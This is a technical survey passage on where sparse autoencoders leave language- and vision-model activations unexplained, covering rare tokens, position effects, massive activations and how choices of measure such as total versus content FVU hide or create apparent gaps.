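On Qwen, the general SAE, trained on English educational web pages, explained 0.719 of the variance on text like its training data but only 0.455 on Russian. The added latents closed that gap completely, so the gap came from the SAE's training text and isn't evidence that Qwen represents Russian in a way SAEs can't capture. The choice of text seems to have mattered more than the method, since simply adding 1,024 new latents to the general SAE and training them on UN debates worked equally well, with slightly more latents active.

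Koriagin and colleagues also retrained the whole general SAE on UN debates without adding latents. It then explained 0.850 of the variance there, but its score on general text dropped from 0.719 to 0.515. A dictionary of fixed size that improves on one domain may get much worse on others, so an auditor who specialises an SAE this way has to check both.

### Rare concepts and the worst-explained tokens

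Even within one subject, ordinary SAE training favours common concepts. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to capture rarer ones. Starting from about 9,000 tokens of physics papers, they searched a large web collection for similar passages and fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they found. They then counted the words from physics papers that at least one latent would make the model more likely to produce. The specialised SAE covered many more rare words, often physics terms, than one fine-tuned on the whole collection.

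In a more practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used SAEs to remove gender from a classifier meant to recognise professions from biographies. The classifier had learned to rely on gender because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Removing gender-related latents from a general SAE raised accuracy on the worst-served of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) to 76.0%, while doing the same with SAEs specialised on similar biographies raised it to 88.5%. Most of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier afterwards, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for the general SAE and 89.5% for the specialised ones.

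They also changed what training rewards. Instead of the average loss, their tilted training minimizes

(1/*t*) × log(mean of *e*^(*t* × loss))

When *t* is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as *t* grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For two tokens with losses of 1 and 9, the average is 5, but the tilted loss with *t* = 1 is about 8.3, and training works almost entirely on reducing the second token's loss. In a very small model trained on children's stories, training the SAE with the tilted loss lowered its maximum error on rare tokens but slightly raised its average error. The SAE had only 64 latents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger SAEs. The result still shows that which tokens an SAE explains worst depends partly on the training objective, and every SAE in the comparison by Engels and colleagues was trained to keep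 the average error low.

### From "still hard" to "never explained"

Given these results, a token could stay hard to explain as dictionaries grow for several reasons. It may involve a concept that is too rare for any of the tested dictionaries to learn, or one missing from their training text. It may involve more concepts at once than the limit on active latents allows, which would be consistent with nonlinear error falling when that limit rises. Or the activation may contain dense structure or noise that no sum of a few directions can capture. Only the last reason would justify saying that SAEs can never explain the token, and even then another kind of tool might be able to explain it.

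Some evidence suggests that noise is part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on random noise with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. Error fell with dictionary size as *n*^(−0.04), compared with *n*^(−0.26) for the real activations. At the rate for noise, a dictionary a thousand times larger would remove only about a quarter of the error. Error from a noisy component would therefore seem to level off in any practical experiment, but so would error from structure that SAEs are badly suited to.

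The evidence is also narrow, because the comparison between small and large SAEs covers only one layer of one model at one sparsity level. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still rely on the original regressions for their account of predictable error, and cite no repeat on newer dictionaries. Google's Gemma Scope 2 would be a good place for one, since it has SAEs with up to about a million latents at four depths in every Gemma 3 model. Google trained these SAEs with a different recipe, so a repeat could show whether the same pattern of hard tokens appears when both the model and the training method change.

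On current evidence, an auditor who finds a badly explained region shouldn't expect a larger general dictionary to fix it. The auditor should try training latents on that kind of text rather than give up on the region.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would choose the hard tokens in advance. Researchers could take a general SAE, score every token by its squared error relative to the activation's squared distance from the mean, and list the worst tenth. They would set aside half of the documents for testing and then compare four alternatives on the listed tokens in that half, all with the same number of active latents:

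- a much larger general SAE;
- an SAE of the original size, trained again from a different random start;
- the original SAE with a few thousand latents added, trained on its errors in passages similar to the hard ones;
- the original SAE with equally many latents added, trained on its errors in random passages.

The retrained SAE controls for tokens that one SAE explains badly because of bad luck in its training run, since any new SAE would explain those better. The latents trained on random passages show how much of the improvement comes from extra capacity alone.

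A lower error would not by itself show that the added latents had found real concepts. In the simplest artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, where all 3,200 true directions were equally common, one SAE design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. The researchers should also plant a few known directions in the activations, at realistic frequencies, and check whether the added latents recover them.

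If the latents trained on similar passages explained the hard tokens almost as well as the average token, and the larger SAE and the latents trained on random passages did not, the original dictionary was missing concepts that better-chosen training text can supply. If the latents trained on similar passages recovered the planted directions but did not reduce the nonlinear error, missing concepts would be a poor explanation for the remaining error. The next step would be to raise the limit on active latents, and then to add a small component that doesn't have to be sparse. If raising the limit helped, that would mean the tokens involve many concepts at once. If only the dense component helped, that would be the best evidence yet that some tokens need a different kind of tool.

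## Which tokens and positions are explained worst

In ordinary text, SAEs reconstruct later tokens worse than the first few in a passage, and rare tokens worse than common ones. They also seem to capture wording more readily than meaning that spans many tokens. This evidence comes from separate experiments on different models, and only some of the experiments measured reconstruction error.

### Early and late positions

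Lieberum and colleagues plotted squared error against position for SAEs with about 131,000 latents in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using passages of 1,024 tokens. For attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, the error starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. The error for attention outputs then keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly. The residual stream error rises throughout and levels off more gradually. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention contributes most when there is plenty of earlier text to draw on, whereas much of what an MLP does, such as recognising short word sequences, needs little context.

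A simpler reason may be that early positions have fewer possible activations. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, point out that an activation depends only on the tokens up to its position. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it has at most about 50,000 possible activations at the first position and 2.5 billion at the second. The same early activations recur often in training, so an SAE can more or less memorise them.

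But the curves show squared error rather than FVU. If activations vary less at the third token than at the three-hundredth, an SAE could have lower squared error at the third and still leave the same share of the variance unexplained at both. The loss increase was also slightly lower for the first few tokens, which suggests that the SAE does explain them better, though that measurement was noisy.

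*AdaptiveK* (2025) appears to be a counterexample. It presents an SAE that adjusts its number of active latents to the estimated complexity of the text, and reports a cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction of 0.954 to 0.957 at every position tested. If the reconstruction were scaled optimally, between 8.4% and 9.0% of the activation's squared length would remain unexplained. The design may even out the error by using more latents on harder text. The Gemma curves also flatten after the start of a passage, so the two results are easier to reconcile there.

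### Text longer than the training passages

A much larger position effect appears when the text is longer than any passage the SAE was trained on. RES-JB, an early set of SAEs for the smallest GPT-2 model, was trained on 128-token passages of web text. On 1,024-token passages, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents both stay normal up to about position 128 and then rise sharply. The early layers are worst affected, while the last layer stays normal until about position 200. Substituting the reconstructions for the model's activations also damages its predictions more at late positions.

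At the input to the first layer, the cause is almost certainly how GPT-2 marks position. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, and the SAE was never trained on the vectors for later positions. This explanation is weaker for deeper layers, where activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is only a small part of the total. The size of the activations isn't the cause, since they are no larger at late positions.

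Longer training passages seem to prevent this within the range they cover. *AdaptiveK* used contexts of 1,024 tokens, and the curves Lieberum and colleagues plotted have no sudden jump up to that length. Neither result covers a transcript of 50,000 tokens, so an auditor who uses an SAE to analyze one should first check how the error changes along it.

### Context that carries over

Some of the error on later tokens comes from information that the model has carried forward. A standard SAE encodes each activation separately, without using the latents that were active a few tokens earlier. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of what this costs, which adds a correction to the reconstruction at position *t*:

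corrected reconstruction = Sae(*x*(*t*)) + *D*(*w* ⊙ *h*(*t* − τ))

Here *h*(*t* − τ) holds the latents from τ tokens earlier, *w* holds one fitted weight per latent, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. On new text, the correction removed part of the SAE's error, but it helped less as τ grew. It did not help when the earlier latents came from text made by splicing together sentences from different documents. The recoverable part of the error therefore depends on the true preceding text, perhaps through its topic or style.

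The proposed remedy gives each latent a running average, *s*(*t*) = λ*s*(*t* − 1) + (1 − λ)*h*(*t*), with its own learned λ. A latent with λ = 0.9 loses half of its stored activity in about seven tokens, and one with λ = 0.99 in about 69. These SAEs reconstruct activations only about as well as the best standard ones, so they have not closed the reconstruction gap. Their benefit so far is that they represent persistent information in separate latents.

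### Common and rare tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm found that some short token sequences, called n-grams, are more than a million times as common in the training text as an arbitrary n-gram. Training therefore favours them over rare combinations of distant words, just as it favours common concepts.

They found that, as expected, the error on a single token falls as the token's frequency rises in three layers of RES-JB. The pattern is weaker for pairs of tokens. They tested each token on its own, directly after the marker that starts a passage, so the results show which tokens the SAE has memorised. The test does not measure the error on a rare word in the middle of a paragraph.

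Much of the dictionary is used for this memorising. An estimated 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, most latents responded to at least one of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. The rest tended to have more interesting meanings. But a latent that responds to a common word can still represent something deeper, as a latent for sadness should respond to "sad".

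Counts of dedicated latents show a similar pattern after adjusting for the number of tokens in each frequency band. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for latents in GPT-2's first layer that respond almost entirely to a single token. Only 5.7% of these were for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, 66.5% were for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, and 27.8% were for the rest. They call the middle band a "Goldilocks zone". But the rarest band contains about 40,000 tokens, so the top band has roughly eight times as many dedicated latents per token as the rarest, and the middle band about eleven times as many.

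### A table of tokens beside the dictionary

To free the dictionary from memorising tokens, Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

Sae(*x*) = *Dh* + *b* + *T*(token)

The encoder stays the same. The decoder adds the vector for the current token, *T*(token), so the latents only have to supply what the context changes. Each vector starts as the model's activation for that token without any context, so even the rarest token begins with a sensible vector.

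Suppose the activation for "bank" in a passage about rivers is (4, 1), where the 4 comes from the word itself and the 1 from the context. An ordinary SAE that has one latent for each direction, but may use only one of them, will use the word latent, because that leaves a squared error of 1 out of a squared length of 17, while the context latent would leave 16. If the table already supplies (4, 0), only the context is left to represent, so the SAE will use the context latent.

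In layer 8 of the small GPT-2 model, SAEs with the table reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the final scores of ordinary SAEs in a sixth to a tenth of the training time. On Pythia 1.4B, a larger open model, replacing activations with ordinary SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% at three successively deeper layers. With the table, the loss rose by 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. The relative benefit shrank with depth, and all the Pythia SAEs were trained only briefly.

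The latents also seemed to improve. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each SAE on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. They call this result preliminary, and 20 latents per SAE is a very small sample.

These scores are averages over all tokens, so they don't show whether the error fell on rare words or long-range combinations. "Explained" also means less when the table is used, because its entry for "bank" is a dense vector that nobody has broken down into concepts. An auditor learns from it only that the token is "bank", which was already obvious from the text.

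### Code, content words and function words

What a latent for a given token does can also differ between two dictionaries for the same model, and the difference varies with the type of token. Cho and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a community-made set that uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. They found 474 cases in which both dictionaries had a latent for the same token at the same layer.

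They then deleted each latent's contribution and read a provisional prediction from every later layer. For each latent, they counted the layers where deletion changed the prediction significantly. Two matched latents "converge" if their counts differ by at most two.

| Type of token | Matched pairs | Distinct tokens | Pairs that converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 183 | 44 | 93% |
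| Content words | 202 | 91 | 48% |
| Function words | 85 | 21 | 29% |
| Numbers | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 474 | 157 | 62% |

This measures agreement between dictionaries, not reconstruction error. Function words such as "the" and "of" are among the most frequent tokens, so SAEs probably reconstruct them well even though the dictionaries disagree about them. Cho and colleagues suggest that several latents can jointly represent such a common word, and that each training recipe divides the representation among them differently.

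Some of the agreement in these percentages may depend on which layers supplied the pairs, because a latent near the end of the model has few later layers to affect and its two counts can hardly differ by more than two. The categories are also rough. One of the function words is "al", and deleting its latent at layer 22 lowers the model's raw score for that token by 0.38 in one dictionary and 2.72 in the other. Both latents' published labels connect it with the citation phrase "et al.", so it is hardly a function word in the usual sense. That row has only 21 distinct tokens, so a few such cases could change the result.

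### Reasoning and its typical words

Auditors often look for things that no single token expresses, such as a plan or a change of mind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that appear to detect reasoning. For each SAE, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between written-out reasoning and general web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that activate each latent most strongly.

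Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this made between 45% and 90% of the candidates more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, between 23% and 66% of the candidates increased by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Next they used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the candidates that had passed. It guessed what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning so that it should not. None of the 248 passed this test as a genuine reasoning latent. Many turned out to detect openings like "Let's break down" or formal phrases like "We are given".

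Sparsity itself may favour such cues. Ma and colleagues model an activation as a fixed cue plus variation spread over many directions, as when people reason in different words but keep writing "wait". An SAE with a penalty on activity shrinks every latent and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation has an expected squared length of 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each latent. The cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, or 64% of its squared length. A typical direction of variation has strength 0.1 and disappears, and all 100 together keep about 1% of their squared length. The dictionary in this example already contains all of these directions, so adding latents would not help.

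The experiments are less conclusive than "none of 248" sounds. The passages were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for reasoning. Because no latent passed, the results can't show how often the procedure would reject a genuine reasoning latent. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning might be spread over many latents. In that case, an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without any one latent that an auditor could read as reasoning.

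### Dictionaries trained on longer spans

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on units of text larger than a single token. They argue that training an SAE to reconstruct every token's activation rewards it for representing wording and formatting as well as meaning, and that these compete for the same few active latents. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Cross-Chunk SAE uses one span's average to predict that of a neighbouring span, which the model has processed separately. Neighbouring spans usually share a topic but not exact words, so representing the topic helps more with the prediction.

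They trained both, along with token-level SAEs of the same size, on a billion tokens of text with Qwen3.5-9B. A language model then judged 1,000 random latents from each. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a concept that no surface pattern could explain. Of the latents judged, 34.8% were high-level for Mean-Chunk, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE.

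They also tested whether latents for backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another, still worked after they removed cue words like "wait". Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of these passages, while the latents from the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This is some evidence that latents for reasoning can exist and that ordinary training makes them hard to find, although nobody ran adversarial tests on Mean-Chunk's latents as persistently as Ma and colleagues did on theirs. When the cue words were left in, a token-level SAE did best.

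Chunk-level SAEs don't fill the gaps left by a token-level SAE, because they never reconstruct individual tokens. Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk reaches 93.8% of the best possible score, but its target is an average over tokens, so a signal on one token out of 500 shrinks five-hundredfold. Cross-Chunk's score is relative to a dense network that explains only 68% of the variance in the neighbouring span. An auditor might use a chunk-level SAE to find suspicious passages, but would need a token-level tool to find a one-word trigger.

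### Languages and chat templates

The clearest measured gap between languages is still between English and Russian, in the general SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B. Chat transcripts also contain fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they left out the tokens that introduce the user's message, because those tokens' activations are much larger than the rest and identical in every document. An average score for these SAEs therefore doesn't measure how well they would handle those tokens.

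Replacing the chat model's activations on user messages with a base-model SAE's reconstructions sometimes improved the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues' explanation is that chat tuning doesn't train the model to predict what users write, so its predictions there may be poor to begin with. A low loss increase on a user's message is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has captured how the model processed it. Newer dictionaries make it easier to compare base-model SAEs with chat-model ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model SAE in that set has a counterpart tuned for the chat model.

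### What a map of the error would need

A proper map would record the squared error, the number of active latents and the loss increase for each token. It would label each token by position, frequency in the SAE's training text, type and language, with a separate category for template tokens. The results have to be broken down by combination of labels because function words are also common words, so an average for either group mixes the effects of type and frequency. Five bands of position, five of frequency and six types already make 150 combinations. The 247,000 activations that Engels and colleagues used would give about 1,650 per combination if they were spread evenly, but rare tokens at early positions would have almost none, so researchers would have to collect text specifically for those combinations.

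To map how reconstruction error varies across languages, researchers need the same content in each language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses a similar design to test the written labels of latents, varying language, script and wording. Researchers could apply that design to reconstruction error.

Each cell also needs two versions of FVU, one relative to the global mean and one relative to the token's own mean. Suppose activations for "the" have an average squared distance of 100 from the global mean, and 80 of that is common to every "the". An SAE that leaves an error of 15 has an FVU of 0.15 by the usual, global-mean formula. The variance around the mean activation for "the" is only 20, so the second FVU is 0.75, which shows that the SAE misses most of the variation due to context even though it captures what is common to every "the".

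Finally, the map should state how much of the variation in error its labels account for. Token identity predicted error only weakly in most of the layers that Engels and colleagues tested, so error will probably vary a lot among tokens in the same cell. The map should therefore give the 90th and 99th percentiles of error for each cell and list the cell's worst passages, which researchers can check against a second SAE trained from a different random start.

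## How the choice of measure hides or creates gaps

The way researchers measure coverage can hide a real gap or create a difference that has little to do with the model. For reconstruction scores, massive activations are the main cause of both problems. Scores for the importance of single latents also depend heavily on the token at which researchers measure them.

### What massive activations are

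*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a number within an activation as massive if its size is over 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, one layer's output contains about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

These values always appear in the same few places in the list, and only on a few tokens. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token of a passage has them. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break also has them, and in Mixtral 8x7B, some words like "and" and "of" have them as well.

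The model depends on these values, although they hardly vary. When Sun and colleagues set the four values in Llama 2 7B to zero, its average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the values to their averages instead didn't change accuracy. The values therefore act like constants built into the model and contain almost no information about the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one or two early blocks, which add them to the residual stream. They stay there through the middle layers until blocks near the end cancel them. Their values rise together in nearly fixed ratios, so they always push the activation in nearly the same direction. Design changes can prevent massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, but most of today's widely used open models have them.

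A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose each activation has 4,000 numbers with an ordinary variance of 0.25 each, or 1,000 in total. If one token in a hundred has a value of 2,000 along a single direction where the others have about zero, that direction gains a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,000² = 39,600, which is about 98% of the new total. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, the direction with the most variance (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the total.

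### Total and content FVU

The formula that splits total FVU between PC1 and everything outside it, which Delisle and Tan call "content", follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The error along PC1 is at right angles to the rest of the error, so their squared lengths add up to the total. The squared error in each part is the variance there multiplied by that part's FVU, and dividing the sum by the total variance gives the formula. Less than 0.3% of their SAEs' error lies along PC1, so if PC1 holds a share *w*₁ of the variance,

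FVU_content ÷ FVU_total ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − *w*₁)

The measured ratios matched this formula to within 0.2%. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Share of variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
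| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the content variance. Their total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 180 times lower than that of the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, but their content FVU is the highest in the table. Most of the apparent difference between models comes from the size of their massive activations.

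These SAEs were small and trained on only five million tokens, so better ones would probably leave less content unexplained. In many published dictionaries, including Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, content FVU is typically only 2 to 5% higher than total FVU. In Gemma Scope 2, it is typically 2.1 times total FVU. The first three differences are small partly because of how the dictionaries' makers prepare the activations. For example, OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length. For one of them, content FVU is 1.03 times total FVU when measured on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times when measured in the original units.

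A good total FVU can hide very poor reconstruction of a few tokens. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, is an example. Its training data excluded extremely large activations. Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs, at layer 18 of Qwen3 8B, and got a total FVU of 0.225 on all tokens. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations worsened the score to 0.329, even though the SAE had reconstructed those tokens very poorly. With them included, content FVU was 20.8, about twenty times worse than predicting the mean activation for every token.

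### Important latents that do not recur

Massive activations also affect which latents seem to matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then retrained the SAE from a different random start and looked for latents pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in the other run, whereas about 27 would be expected to have no match if the 50 were chosen at random.

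An SAE can build a single direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (10, 0, 0). It could use one latent along PC1, or it could use (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each at a strength of 8.33, because their second components cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the cosine similarity between a latent from one pair and a latent from the other is only 0.36. TopK training doesn't favor any of these solutions, because it limits the number of active latents and not their strength.

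Removing one latent from such a pair leaves a large sideways part that was never in the model's activation. In the example, the result is (5, 6.67, 0) or (5, −6.67, 0). Delisle and Tan tested whether this explains the high importance scores by deleting only the sideways part of each top latent, which leaves the reconstruction along PC1 intact. In four models, this caused 88 to 100% of the average rise in loss. These latents therefore get high importance scores mainly because removing them upsets a cancellation inside the SAE.

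An auditor who starts with the top of such a ranking could therefore waste a lot of time. Delisle and Tan tested whether they could switch Pythia 1.4B's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. They never succeeded with the original ranking. They succeeded 32% of the time after first excluding the latents that pointed even slightly along PC1, which were about 1% of the total.

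The figure of 47 out of 50 also depends on the measure. It comes from setting a latent to zero, which is a drastic change. When the latent's active values were instead replaced with other values it takes elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. The problem remained in Pythia 1.4B, where only 27.5% recurred under the same method.

### Training without the dominant direction

The proposed fix is to subtract the PC1 part from every activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. With this fix, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the models where top latents had previously recurred less often than average. Content FVU fell in all nine models measured, including from 0.330 to 0.218 in Qwen. Using Qwen's reconstructions also increased the loss by 44% less than before.

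Qwen gained most because, on tokens with massive activations, its SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents for PC1, which left almost none for the content. These tokens were under 2% of the total, but their squared error outside PC1 was 18 times that of ordinary tokens before the fix and 2.5 times after it. So the original SAE explained these tokens badly, but the total score looked excellent because their PC1 part was huge and well reconstructed.

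In the other eight models, the fix reduced content FVU by only 0.8 to 4.9%, so most of their content error has some other cause. Across the whole dictionary, between 32% and 56% of latents still had no match in another run. The top latents became easier to describe in words in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but harder in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

The fix also leaves PC1 unexplained. An auditor can probably ignore it in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, where replacing each token's PC1 value with the average for its position barely changed the loss. In Qwen, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44. PC1 might hold hidden content there, but the loss could also have risen because Qwen's massive activations fall at different positions in different passages, so an average by position would put them in the wrong places.

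### Dropping the first token

In some models, leaving out the first token is enough. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1 without it:

| Model | Share on PC1, all tokens | Share on PC1, first token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when ranking latents also raised the recurring share of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. But dropping the first token does almost nothing for Qwen, whose massive activations also occur on later tokens. For Llama, it works only when every passage begins with the special start marker. Without the marker, the first principal component still holds 91% of the variance after the first token is dropped.

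If massive activations occur mainly near the start of a passage, the length of the passages affects the score. Delisle and Tan tested one published SAE for Pythia 160M on passages of three lengths:

| Passage length in tokens | Share on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The SAE's total FVU is five times higher on the longest passages than on the shortest, although its content FVU is slightly lower. The first tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so PC1 holds less of the variance and the same content error is a larger fraction of the total. Someone comparing short chat messages with long documents could easily mistake the higher total FVU for a gap in coverage.

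### Outlier patches in images

Vision models have a version of massive activations. A few image patches, often in plain background areas, have activations with much larger norms than the rest. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained SAEs on twelve vision models and scored these outlier patches separately. In every model, the SAE reconstructed them better than the average patch. For CLIP-B/16, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, FVU was 0.021 on outlier patches and 0.099 on all patches. The SAE also used fewer latents on outlier patches, about 13 each compared with 30.

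The overall score therefore makes the ordinary patches look better explained than they are. The size of this effect depends on the outliers' share of the variance, which Ro and colleagues do not report. If the outliers accounted for half of the variance, and both figures used the same mean, FVU on the ordinary patches would be 0.177.

Ordinary patches also seem to contain most of the local detail. When Ro and colleagues removed the latents that respond mainly to outlier patches, a simple classifier that labels each part of an image scored 26.0, compared with 25.9 before. Removing the other latents cut the score to 11.7.

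Whether a patch is an outlier depends on its surroundings as well as its content. Ro and colleagues cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared the area the two crops shared. CLIP-B/16's attention to outlier patches moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths, about twice as far as its attention to other patches. The same piece of sky might therefore be explained well in one crop and badly in the other.

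In DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, PC1 holds 96% of the variance across patches, and Delisle and Tan measured a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. They also tested a version trained with registers, extra tokens that give the model somewhere other than background patches to store intermediate results. In that version, PC1's share dropped to 4% and total FVU rose to 0.428. By total FVU, registers made the model 33 times harder to explain, but content FVU rose only from 0.343 to 0.441.

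Models that read both text and images can have the same problem. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B have massive values in the same two hidden-state dimensions as the first text token. A comparison of text and image coverage in such a model could easily depend on how many of these tokens each group contains.

### Measuring a latent where it is most active

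Noël is concerned about the usual practice of testing a latent at the token where it is most active. Suppose two dictionaries contain the same latent, and in both, removing it changes the model's prediction by 0.1 at token A and by 0.5 at token B. If the latent is most active at A in one dictionary and at B in the other, researchers will report a fivefold difference between the dictionaries, even though the latent has the same effect in both at each token.

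To find out how often this happens, Noël trained six SAEs for each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. The six SAEs for each model had the same random start, so each latent began with the same direction in all six. One was the reference, and each of the others differed from it in one training choice. Two kept their decoders close to the random start, to different degrees. Of the other three, one had a learning rate ten times lower, one had half as many active latents, and one was trained on the same text in a different order.

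On Gemma 2 2B, any two of the six dictionaries agreed on a latent's most active token for 13.9% of latents. Picking at random from the tokens where the latent is active would give 3.5% agreement. Six published dictionaries from Gemma Scope agreed more often, with pairs agreeing on 30 to 48% of their matched latents, and on at most about 60% even when the latents had almost identical directions.

Noël then removed each latent at up to six tokens, recorded how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and split the variation in these effects by source. Disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents made up 7.6% of the variation on Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% on Gemma 3 1B when each dictionary was tested at its own preferred tokens. When the same latents were tested at shared tokens, these shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. The 0.0% means only that any such disagreement was too small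 to detect.

The method for choosing the shared tokens made some difference. The original method favoured tokens where the latent was strongly active in all six dictionaries, which might avoid the tokens they disagree about. A less selective method still gave 0.0% for Gemma 2 2B but 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, so only about half of the improvement on Gemma 3 1B is secure. The test also covered only latents that were active at a common token in all six dictionaries, which were 55% of latents on one model and 35% on the other. It used SAEs trained on only 12 million tokens, because no published set of dictionaries shares a random start.

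In an earlier breakdown for Gemma 2 2B, 67.4% of the variation in latents' importance was between different tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary, so disagreement between dictionaries was not the largest source. Noël could predict almost none of this token-to-token variation from the token's position or from how active the latent was there. A single number for a latent's importance is therefore unreliable even within one dictionary.

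Reading every latent at a fixed position can cause a different error. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines scores that read latents only at the last token of a text. In 548 cases, setting a latent to zero had a noticeable estimated effect on the output. In 213 of these, the latent was never active at the last token, so these scores would miss it.

Noël proposes that papers report which tokens they used and how many per latent, leave out special tokens, and give the range of results across several training choices. Noël also proposes dividing each effect by the size of the change made to the activation, which can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison, the rarest latents of a trained dictionary had about 0.7 times the effect of similar latents in a random one, but 1.7 times the effect per unit of change.

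The advice about special tokens comes from a Gemma Scope SAE whose explained variance fell from 0.863 to −3.5 when the first token was included. Including the first token improved the score for most of the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, probably because those SAEs had learned to reconstruct it, while Gemma Scope SAEs were trained without start tokens.

### Which gaps survive the corrections

Researchers can check whether a measure hides or creates a gap by changing only the measure and keeping the dictionary and text fixed. The error outside PC1 is a real gap that the total score hid. Pythia's apparent trouble with long passages disappears when researchers switch to content FVU, so the original measure created that gap. Most of the disagreement that Noël studied also disappears when researchers test every dictionary at the same tokens.

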